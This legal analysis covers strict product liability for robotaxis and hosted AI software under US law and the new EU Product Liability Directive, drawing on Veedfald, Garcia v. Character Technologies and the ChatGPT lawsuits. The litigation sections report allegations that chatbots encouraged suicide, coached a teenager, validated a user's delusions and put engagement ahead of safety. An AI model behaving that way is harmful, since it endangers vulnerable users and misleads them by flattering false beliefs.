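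The passenger could also rely on the duties California imposes on carriers. Anyone who carries people for payment must use the utmost care, a higher standard than ordinary negligence. A separate provision requires the carrier to supply vehicles that are safe and fit for their purpose, and no degree of care excuses a failure to do so. Read literally, that provision comes close to strict liability for the car, without requiring that the car be classed as a product. In *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005), which concerned a Disneyland ride, the California Supreme Court held that even a roller coaster operator could be a carrier. A robotaxi company that charges for trips fits that category more naturally. But these duties protect only passengers, not the road worker, and not every state has kept the higher standard of care. New York's highest court replaced it with ordinary reasonable care in 1998.

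Both of them could also sue the companies that supplied the car or its parts. These companies did sell something, so strict liability applies if a brake or a sensor was defective. A supplier can also be liable if it took a substantial part in fitting a sound component into the finished system and that integration caused the defect. Neither rule helps the injured person if the brakes and sensors worked and the driving software chose the wrong lane, which is how Waymo explained at least some of the incidents in May. The company that wrote the software and ran the car might then be liable only if the injured person could prove it had been careless.

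## A hospital that made its own product: the Veedfald judgment and the new EU liability rules

In the United States, it is uncertain whether a company that keeps its product can be strictly liable for it. In 2001, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question, finding that a Danish hospital that made a fluid used by another hospital could be liable for it even though the fluid had never been for sale. A new EU directive, which covers products from December 9, 2026, puts this idea into legislation and expressly applies strict liability to software.

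### The lost kidney

On November 21, 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark. After doctors removed the kidney, staff flushed it with a defective fluid to prepare it for the transplant. The fluid caused a blockage in an artery, which made the kidney unusable for any transplant. The dispensary of another hospital had made the fluid for use at Skejby, and the Århus district authority owned and ran both hospitals, according to the Court of Justice's *Veedfald* (2001).

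Veedfald claimed compensation under the Danish law that implemented the EU's 1985 product liability directive. The directive made producers strictly liable for defective products but excused a producer who could prove that he "did not put the product into circulation". The authority said it had never put the fluid into circulation. It also relied on an exemption for products made without an economic purpose, because public money funded both hospitals. A Danish court dismissed the claim in 1997. Veedfald appealed, and Denmark's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

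### The argument that the fluid never left its maker's control

The authority argued that Veedfald had not intended to buy the fluid, that the fluid was strictly for internal use, and that it had never left the "sphere of control" formed by the dispensary and the doctors treating him. A robotaxi company could make much the same argument about a car that it builds, owns, operates and parks in its own depot.

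The authority and the Danish government also argued more broadly that the directive could not cover a product used in providing a service, because the EU had no legislation on liability for services. The Court answered in paragraph 12 of the judgment that the case concerned a defect in a product used during a service, not a defect in the service itself. A surgeon's carelessness would have been a defect in the service.

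The directive did not define "put into circulation", so in paragraphs 14 to 16 the Court looked at the directive's purpose. The directive's basic principle was that producers are liable without fault when their defective products cause damage, so the Court read the exemptions narrowly. The exemption for products not put into circulation was mainly for cases in which somebody other than the producer had caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. The directive also excluded private uses and uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before the product was finished. The authority had finished the fluid and used it as planned, so the fluid fit none of these cases.

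In paragraph 17, the Court reasoned that it was not decisive that the fluid had stayed within the producer's sphere of control, because the person it was intended for "must bring himself within that sphere of control". A patient cannot have a transplant without going into the hospital. Once he is there, it cannot matter whether the hospital made the fluid or bought it from somebody else, as it might have done here. The Court concluded in paragraph 18 that a defective product is put into circulation when a provider uses it in a specific medical service of this kind.

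The opposite result would have been hard to defend, because a hospital could have escaped strict liability by making the fluid itself, even though an outside supplier of the same fluid would have been strictly liable.

The Court also rejected the argument about public funding. Denmark and Ireland had warned that strict liability would harm public health systems, but the Court held that making the fluid was still an economic activity, not charity. The authority had admitted at the hearing that a private hospital would have been liable. A company therefore can't avoid the directive merely by offering a service free of charge.

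Veedfald's loss was also hard to classify, because the kidney was outside both brothers' bodies when the fluid ruined it. The Court left it to the Danish courts to decide whether this was personal injury, damage to property or a non-material loss under national law. But if the other conditions for liability were met, they could not refuse all compensation on the ground that the loss fitted none of these categories.

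Five years later, in a case about a vaccine that a French producer had passed to its British subsidiary, the Court of Justice (2006) held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process. This definition seems narrower than the approach in Veedfald, since Århus had never marketed its fluid. The rulings are compatible because they served different purposes. The vaccine case concerned the start of a ten-year time limit, which has to be certain for both sides, while Veedfald concerned an exemption that the Court had reason to read narrowly.

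### A mattress that somebody else made

Thomas Dutrueux was 13 when a heated mattress with a defective temperature control burned him during an operation in Besançon, France, in October 2000. The hospital had acquired the mattress from somebody else. French case law made public hospitals pay for injuries from failed equipment even when they were not at fault, and a court awarded Dutrueux €9,000. The hospital appealed, arguing that under the EU directive only the manufacturer could be liable.

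The Court of Justice's *Dutrueux* (2011) held that the hospital's liability was outside the directive, because a hospital that uses equipment it has acquired is not part of the chain that produces and markets that equipment. *Opinion of Advocate General Mengozzi* (2011) had advised the Court along the same lines, noting that the patient, Dutrueux, had come for treatment and not to buy a mattress. France could keep its stricter rule for hospitals as long as the patient and the hospital could still bring a claim against the manufacturer.

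The directive applied to the Århus authority and not to the Besançon hospital because the authority produced the fluid as well as providing the service. In both cases the directive made the producer liable for the defect. *Veedfald* therefore makes it harder in the EU than in the US for a producer to avoid strict liability by describing its business as a service.

### What the new directive covers

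The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. It originally covered only products after that date, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

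A large software update may bring an older product under the new rules. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new from the time it is modified. Where no other safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. An update that let a 2025 robotaxi use freeways for the first time might meet this test, but a routine correction probably would not.

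The directive defines a product as any movable item, and expressly includes electricity and software. Software counts whether it is on a device, in the cloud or available by subscription. Information does not count, nor does free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive also excludes services as such, which raises the question of when hosted software, such as a chatbot, is a service.

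A digital service can still count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. A flaw in the service can then make the whole product defective. One example in the recitals is the traffic data that a navigation system receives. A robotaxi's remote assistance might also qualify. If it does, the remote worker's wrong answer in Waymo's school bus incident of January 2026 could count as a defect in the car. But the examples in the recitals are mostly automated functions, and a court could decide that a human's answer is part of the transport service instead.

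### Products made for the maker's own use

The directive applies to products that are placed on the market or, if nobody has supplied them to others before their first use, put into service. Either step must happen in the course of a commercial activity, but nobody has to pay. The recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that may go straight into use.

Article 4(10)(c) completes the rule by defining "manufacturer" to include anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) traces this combination of definitions to the *Veedfald* judgment. The institute is an independent body of European lawyers and scholars whose earlier proposals influenced the directive. The recitals also mention products made for a publicly funded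 service, which fairly describes the fluid from Århus.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, but a company that uses its own product to earn money would find that very hard to prove.

### Defects in a product its maker still controls

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the general public, not of the particular claimant. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including:

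- foreseeable use, which can include misuse by children or people who are not concentrating
- any ability to learn or acquire new features after release
- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- a recall or other safety intervention.

A recall is therefore evidence of a defect, but it doesn't create a presumption of one. A better version doesn't prove that the previous one was defective either, so a company can release an update without admitting a defect. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

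Under this definition, a court can look at what the software did. The European Law Institute points out that nobody has to examine the code or compare it with a correct version. That may be easier for an injured person than the usual US test for design defects, which involves identifying a reasonable alternative design. But the public is not entitled to perfect safety, and some software errors are unavoidable. Courts will have to decide how many mistakes people should expect from a driverless car, and that number will presumably fall as the technology improves. It is also unsettled whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits.

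Courts normally judge a product's safety as of the day it went on the market or into service. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, Article 7 instead uses the moment the product leaves its control. A manufacturer that can supply software updates has control, even if somebody else owns the product. A car in a manufacturer-owned fleet stays under the manufacturer's control while it is in use, so a court would probably judge it by the safety people could expect on the day of the accident.

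Control also limits the maker's defenses under Article 11. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defense if the defect comes from software, a related service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within their control. Waymo attributed its school bus failures to a software release from August 2025. Under the new directive, it could not defend itself by showing that its cars had been safe when they first entered service.

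A company that withholds an update needed for safety may have to pay for the resulting harm, although the directive does not itself require companies to provide updates. The recitals make an exception when the company cannot control installation, for example when the owner never installed an update it had supplied. That exception does not cover a company that owns the cars and installs its own updates.

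Another defense applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, and the recitals extend the relevant period until the product leaves the manufacturer's control. The defense would therefore be weak after several similar incidents, even if nobody could have foreseen the first. Member states may exclude this defense in some circumstances, and Finland plans to keep doing so.

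### Who can recover, and for what

Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, can suffer compensable damage under Article 6. They can recover for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

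Suppose a driverless car hits a road worker and breaks the worker's personal phone and a drill used only on the job. The worker could recover for the injury and the phone, even if the phone was sometimes used for work, but not for the drill. Data used even partly for work is excluded. If the car blocked a street and a shop lost a day's trade, the shop would have no claim under the directive, which does not cover purely financial loss. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive, although other laws may provide a remedy.

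The 1985 directive covered property damage only above €500, and the new one has no threshold. National law determines how much to award and whether to compensate pain and suffering, but it may not cap a manufacturer's total liability. A company cannot exclude liability by contract, so a clause in a robotaxi app's terms of use would not block a passenger's claim.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market or into service, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product, while an ordinary update does not.

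### Getting evidence from the company

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In a robotaxi case, most of the evidence would be in the company's logs. Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented facts that make the claim plausible. A video of the crash and a police report might be enough. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them.

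Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). But Article 9 helps only someone who is already suing. Duties to report a danger to regulators come from other EU laws.

Article 10 then lets courts presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

| What happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
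|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
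| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both, depending on which the claimant has shown to be likely |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, much like the one that injured Gladys Escola. A car that drives between cones into a lane where people are working probably counts too. A car that swerves to avoid a cyclist and hits a parked van is a less clear case.

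The last row of the table matters most in harder cases. A claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but need not explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so its records are useful to it too. A complete log might show that the car behaved properly and somebody else caused the crash.

### Which countries have changed their laws

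Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

Germany has since moved from the second group to the first. Its parliament, the Bundestag, passed a new product liability law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9. Austria's consultation on its draft ended on November 12, but by December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

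The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, and an injured person normally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Until a country passes its law, courts there must interpret their existing rules in line with the directive as far as they can. Courts may be able to treat software as a product this way, but creating a new presumption through interpretation is harder. National laws may also differ after they pass. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier to show "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold.

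### One robotaxi, three owners

The European Law Institute works through two versions of an example in which a defect in a driverless car's software causes an accident that injures the passenger and a bystander.

In the first, the maker sells the car through a retailer to the person who rides in it. The car is clearly a product on the market, and the maker is strictly liable to both injured people if the car was defective. The retailer is liable only if no company higher up the chain in the EU can be identified and the retailer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

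In the second, the maker sells the car to a fleet operator, which sells rides. The maker is still strictly liable for the defect because it placed the car on the market. The operator provides a service, like the hospital that bought the mattress, so its liability depends on national law, which can also impose strict liability. Germany, for example, holds the keeper of a car liable for injuries without proof of fault. An operator could also become a manufacturer under the directive if it substantially modified the car without the maker's consent, or presented itself as the maker by using its own brand.

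The institute does not work through a third version, in which the maker keeps the car and sells rides itself. It does contrast a taxi company, which uses its vehicle to carry passengers, with a distributor, which hands a vehicle over to a new owner. On that reasoning, the passenger receives a service, and the car has not been placed on the market because the maker has not supplied it to anyone. But the maker has produced the car for its own use and put it into service by using it commercially, so the maker should be strictly liable as the manufacturer if the car is defective. *Veedfald* supports the same result, since a passenger has to enter the company's car just as a patient has to enter the hospital.

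A robotaxi company like Waymo may buy a vehicle from a carmaker and add its own driving system. The fact that the vehicle was already on the market should not protect the company from liability. If it substantially modified the vehicle outside the carmaker's control, it counts as the manufacturer of the modified car. If the carmaker agreed to the modification, the company would probably be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the carmaker. It could also be liable for the driving system as a product in its own right.

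| | Sold to a rider | Sold to a fleet operator | Kept by its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the car comes under the directive | Placing on the market | Placing on the market | Putting into service |
| Who is strictly liable for a defect | The maker | The maker | Probably the maker |
| Who is responsible for the ride as a service | Nobody sells one | The operator, under national law | The maker, under national law |
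| Who could fail to install a safety update | The owner | The operator or the maker | The maker |

Ownership also affects who bears the final cost. If a separate fleet operator or its insurer pays the injured people, it may be able to take over their claims and recover the money from the maker. A maker that owns the fleet can't pass the cost on unless a supplier was also responsible, so it has a good reason to fix the software.

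A maker outside the EU might run its fleet through a European subsidiary. If the maker supplied the cars to the subsidiary, the subsidiary could be liable as their importer. If the two companies were too closely linked for the transfer to count as a supply, the vaccine case suggests that the subsidiary might itself be a producer. Either way, an injured person would have a good argument for suing a company in the EU.

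### What the Court still has to decide

When the maker keeps the car, the bystander's position is less certain than the passenger's. In *Veedfald*, the Court relied on the patient having to enter the producer's sphere of control. A bystander does not enter the robotaxi company's sphere of control, and the car is not intended for the bystander's use, so the company could argue that the ruling covers only customers.

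That argument is probably wrong. The Court was deciding whether the fluid had entered circulation, and the patient's need to enter the hospital was a feature of how the fluid was used. A robotaxi that carries passengers has been put into service, regardless of whom it later hits. The new directive gives a right to compensation to "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product, and its definition of putting into service does not mention the victim. In the institute's two examples, the car is a product for both the bystander's claim and the rider's. It would also be strange to treat the bystander worse only because the maker had kept the car, since the bystander had no say in who owned it.

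The software raises a more serious doubt. The fluid in *Veedfald* was easy to distinguish from the surgery, but a robotaxi's software does the driving, which is most of the service. The European Law Institute warns that the Court might not extend *Veedfald* to software that is closely interwoven with a service. The Institute suggests that it may matter whether the victim was directly exposed to the software's particular risk. This favors both people in the example, because the software controlled the car that injured them. The car is also a physical product whose safety depends on the software. A company that uses its own software to choose which posts people see would have a better case for calling the whole arrangement a service.

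Test drives are another open question. Suppose a prototype hits a pedestrian before the maker has opened its service. The test serves a commercial purpose, so it could count as the car's first use in the course of a commercial activity. But *Veedfald* also left room to exclude products whose manufacture was incomplete, and the company could argue that a prototype is unfinished. The Texas court that decided the tire case in 1978 would probably have accepted a similar argument. In the EU, the argument should be weaker for a car the company considered ready for public roads than for one it was testing on a closed track.

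If product liability did not apply, the pedestrian could still rely on national law, including any strict liability for keepers of cars. People injured by other AI systems may have to prove negligence instead. The European Commission proposed common rules on evidence and proof for such claims in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability rules.

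## Is a hosted chatbot a product? Garcia v. Character Technologies and the European test

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, talked for ten months to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate real and fictional people. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after his last exchange with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was a defective product.

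In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants argued that the chatbot app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in it rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

Unlike a robotaxi, a companion chatbot injures people through words, which US courts have long refused to treat as products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product even when it runs on the provider's servers, but it excludes services, so courts will have to decide which online offerings are products and which are services.

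### Defects in the app and ideas in the app

In Florida, strict liability requires a defective "product", but section 402A, the rule the state's courts adopted, does not define the word. Its examples are tangible things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Before applying the rule to something new, Florida's Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done. The court has extended the rule to injured bystanders and to businesses that lease out products.

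Conway had older decisions on both sides. Courts had rejected product claims over the game Dungeons & Dragons and over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. They treated the book or disk as a product, but not the story it contained. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida case, a person struck by a Lyft driver alleged that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court accepted that the app was a product because the claim concerned a flaw in the app, not any idea it conveyed.

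Garcia's complaint objected to content, namely the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app did not check users' ages, had no adequate way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway treated these as design choices. She reasoned that they could support a product claim because the harmful conversations would not have been possible without them.

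The distinction is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to the model. Character Technologies trained the model that generated the messages Sewell received, but nobody at the company wrote them. If a model tends to encourage suicidal users, a claimant can call this a design defect because better training might remove it, while the company can call it an idea within the app because the harm lies in what the messages mean. Conway did not have to choose between these descriptions, since Garcia had alleged enough other defects.

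The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games without explaining why text generated by a language model expresses anything. If a higher court decides that such text is protected speech, claims about a chatbot's words will become much harder to win, even in states that treat the chatbot as a product.

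Payment did not affect the ruling. The app was free, although Sewell had upgraded to a version that cost $9.99 a month. Conway also did not separate the app on Sewell's phone from the model on the company's servers. Users could also reach Character.AI through a web browser, without downloading anything. Another company might therefore argue that it distributes only a small app and keeps the model, the part that caused the harm, on its own servers.

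### What the ruling decided and how the case ended

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a US court accepts the claimant's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they would plausibly justify a remedy. She therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Other judges may follow her reasoning but do not have to, and only Florida's Supreme Court can settle what counts as a product under Florida law.

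Lawyers have described the ruling differently. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats it as a change in the status of software, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The first description is closer to Conway's words, because she stated a conclusion, but the defendants could have raised the issue again once they had evidence about how the app worked.

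Garcia's case settled before a jury could consider whether the app was defective or an appeals court could review Conway's ruling. Character Technologies, its founders and Google told the court of the agreement in a filing on January 7, 2026. ABC 17 News reported that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

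### Social media, one feature at a time

Most US decisions on whether an online system can be a product concern social media. In 2023 a federal court in California, handling claims that now involve about 1,600 plaintiffs, declined to classify whole platforms as products or services. Instead, it asked of each allegedly defective feature whether people use and receive it much as they do a physical object, or whether the complaint was about ideas. It found that some features were enough like physical objects to count as products. Conway cited the decision and drew a similar line between design and content.

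Carolyn Kuhl, the judge overseeing a parallel group of more than 1,900 lawsuits in California's state courts, reached the opposite conclusion. She held that the platforms were not products, partly because nobody can touch them and partly because every user has a different experience. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, she thought product law, which courts had developed for older problems, was a poor fit for new technology and negligence was better suited to it.

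SCOCAblog, which covers California's Supreme Court, disagrees with her. It argues that although a feed may show each user different posts, the autoplay, notifications and ranking software are the same for everyone, so the company has mass-produced them. This is convincing for features such as autoplay. Ranking software is less uniform because it adapts to each person, so a jury might find it harmless for one user and dangerous for another. But juries already judge ordinary products partly by how different groups foreseeably use them, and a medicine can also be safe for adults and dangerous for children.

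In one of the cases before Kuhl, a young woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, a jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

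The verdict was about negligence, although some summaries describe it as a finding that the platforms were defective. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains no question about strict liability. The jurors found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram. They also found that it knew or should have known of a danger to minors that users would not realize, and failed to warn of it adequately. They found that the negligence and the failure to warn were each a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.

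In June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She ruled that the First Amendment did not bar claims about addictive design, and neither did Section 230, a federal law that protects online companies from liability for what other people post (Daily Journal, *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, 2026).

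Kuhl has also heard a second attempt to bring strict liability claims, this time for R.K.C., a minor from Florida. The Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* reports that she took the question under submission, to rule on later. R.K.C.'s lawyers can presumably point to Florida decisions such as *Garcia* and *Brookes*. If they succeed, Kuhl's court could treat the same app as a product for a child from Florida but as a service for a child from California.

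The disagreement extends to other apps:

| Case | System | What the court did with the product claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Companion chatbot | Allowed those based on the app's design |
| Federal social media litigation | Several platforms | Allowed some, feature by feature |
| *Neville v. Snap* | Snapchat | Let them continue without deciding whether Snapchat was a product |
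| *Brookes v. Lyft* | Ride-hailing app | Held that the app was a product |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Several platforms | Rejected them, but allowed negligence |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* | Facebook | Found the platform "more akin to a service than a product" |
| Three cases on Uber's app | Ride-hailing app | Two state courts found a transport service; a federal court found a product |

The Snapchat case concerned teenagers who died after buying fentanyl from other users. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy", and thought the standard definition of a product predated anything like Snapchat and the question needed evidence. In *Jacobs*, the claims were about Facebook as a whole, and the court did not consider whether its recommendation algorithm was itself a product. Both rulings suggest that claimants do better when they name a specific feature and explain what is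 wrong with it.

Section 230 may matter less for chatbots than it has for social media. A chatbot's replies are not posts by another user, so its provider has a weaker claim to protection. For social media, federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's choice of which posts to show. One court treated the ranking as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect, while another refused to separate the ranking from the posts. In *Garcia*, the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment.

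### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to be handled together under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026). The title does not mean that the court has accepted ChatGPT as a product. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

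In the best-known suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT coached him and that OpenAI's aim of keeping users engaged conflicted with its safety measures. As of early 2026, according to Mondaq, the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI owed the boy a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

Other claims involve someone who may never have used the chatbot. In August 2025 a former technology worker killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of Adams's estate has sued separately in California state court. Strict liability could particularly help her estate because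 it protects bystanders as well as users, but only if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense mainly answers a negligence claim, which depends on what a company could foresee. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), but states have legal tools other than product liability.

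### Whether Congress or the American Law Institute will settle it

Congress could remove the uncertainty by declaring AI systems to be products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would do this and create a federal product liability claim. In its June 2026 survey of US developments, the European Law Institute listed the bill as still pending in the Senate and mentioned a broader draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which its sponsors had circulated in March. Even if the AI LEAD Act passed, an injured person would still have to prove that the system was defective and caused the harm.

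The American Law Institute, whose section 402A shaped the current law, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. The project's second preliminary draft, which its advisers discussed in June 2026, addresses the distinction between products and services. The text is still at an early stage, and even the final version will not bind courts. But judges faced with conflicting decisions may well adopt it, as they did with 402A.

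John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University whom JURIST quotes, opposes applying strict liability. He argues that it compensates visible injuries but discourages companies from releasing systems that do far more good than harm. If a chatbot talks a hundred people out of hurting themselves and encourages one to do it, only the case of the person it encouraged will reach court.

This is a good argument against making companies pay for every injury that follows a conversation. Strict product liability is narrower, because the claimant must prove a defect. California's courts judge a design either by whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect or by whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, a company can present evidence of the good its chatbot does. It would also have to explain why it could not keep those benefits with a safer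 design, such as one that ends a conversation that turns to suicide and directs the user to human help.

### The European test: who is using the software?

The EU's new directive counts hosted software as a product, which is one of the points in dispute in the American cases. But it does not explain how to distinguish software supplied as a service from a service performed with software. A chatbot that answers a user's question seems to fit both descriptions.

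The European Law Institute proposes a test based on who uses the software. Software is a product if a company makes it available as a tool for other people, but the company provides a service if it uses the software itself to do something for them. Similarly, a car's owner decides when and where to drive, while a taxi's passenger relies on a company to choose and operate the vehicle.

The institute thinks product liability makes sense mainly because a maker can check a product for defects before releasing it for others to use later. Hosted software fits this reasoning imperfectly, since the provider keeps running it and can change it at any time. But this control makes faults easier to correct, so it is hardly a reason to excuse the provider.

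To decide who the user is, the institute suggests four criteria:

1. Who chooses this software for the task instead of some other means?
2. Who decides when, how often and in what circumstances it runs?
3. Who enters the prompts, commands or other data?
4. Who has the main responsibility for overseeing and assessing the output?

The table applies them to three systems. The last row gives the classification that the institute reaches or that its examples support.

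| | Companion chatbot | Bank's credit scoring system | Content ranking on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The person chatting | The bank | The platform |
| When it runs | When that person wants to talk | When the bank assesses an application | Whenever somebody opens the feed |
| Who supplies the input | Mostly the person chatting | The bank, using the customer's data | The platform, using posts and records of behavior |
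| Who assesses the output | The person chatting | The bank | The platform in general; the reader sees each result |
| Likely result | A product | A service to the customer; a product as far as its developer is concerned | Part of a service, though the ranking software may itself be a product |

The institute considers the companion chatbot a clear case of a product. In its example, a lonely person asks a chatbot for advice, the chatbot strongly suggests suicide, and the person is severely injured in an attempt. Because the injured person is the user, the chatbot is a product, and its provider can be strictly liable if the chatbot is defective.

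With credit scoring, whether the system is a product depends on whose liability is at issue. A bank that can run its customers' data through the system whenever it likes is the system's user, and the customer receives a service from the bank. If an outside company developed the system, that company supplied a product to the bank. If the bank instead sends the data to a credit bureau, which runs its own software and returns a score, the bureau is the user. This classification will rarely help a rejected borrower, whose purely financial loss falls outside the directive.

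The same distinction matters much more in medicine. If a hospital uses an AI system that misses a patient's cancer, the hospital has provided a service, but the system's developer can be strictly liable as the maker of a product. If the patient instead photographs a mole with a phone app that wrongly indicates it is harmless, the patient is the user and the app is a product.

Content ranking is the least certain of the three. A reader opens the app but does not choose how the platform orders its posts, and may not know that software does it. The institute therefore thinks ranking may be an inseparable part of a larger service. The platform could still be liable on a different legal basis, as the maker of the ranking software.

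### Where the criteria give no clear answer

Companion chatbots are less straightforward than the institute's example suggests. The person chatting writes the messages, but the company usually adds instructions that the person never sees. On Character.AI, users could create characters by entering a name and a description, but according to the complaint in *Garcia*, these characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. Some companion apps also send the first message, and many providers run automatic checks on conversations, a form of oversight. A provider could use all of this to argue that it operates the chatbot and merely lets people talk to it.

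This argument should fail for an ordinary companion chatbot, because the person using it still decides what to discuss and acts on the replies. Similarly, a carmaker doesn't become the driver by deciding how the brakes respond, even if it receives data from every trip.

An airline's customer service chatbot is harder to classify. The airline has chosen the software, and customers have to use it if they want to change a flight. But the customers decide when to use it, type the questions and are the first to see the answers. The chatbot looks like a service under the first criterion and a product under the next two. The fourth could support either classification, since customers expect an airline to take responsibility for what its staff tell them and may expect the same of its chatbot. The institute does not rank the criteria or explain what a court should do when they conflict.

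The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of this. It normally interprets such rules only after a national court refers a question to it, so an answer could take years. The institute calls its test tentative, and judges can choose a different one.

Chatbots released before December 9, 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, unless their providers substantially modify them. Switching to a new model might count as a substantial modification if the provider had not foreseen the change and it made the chatbot more dangerous.

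### Three routes to liability

The institute describes three ways an online offering could lead to strict liability. The first and simplest applies when the offering is itself software that the company makes available for others to use. A companion chatbot qualifies under the four criteria.

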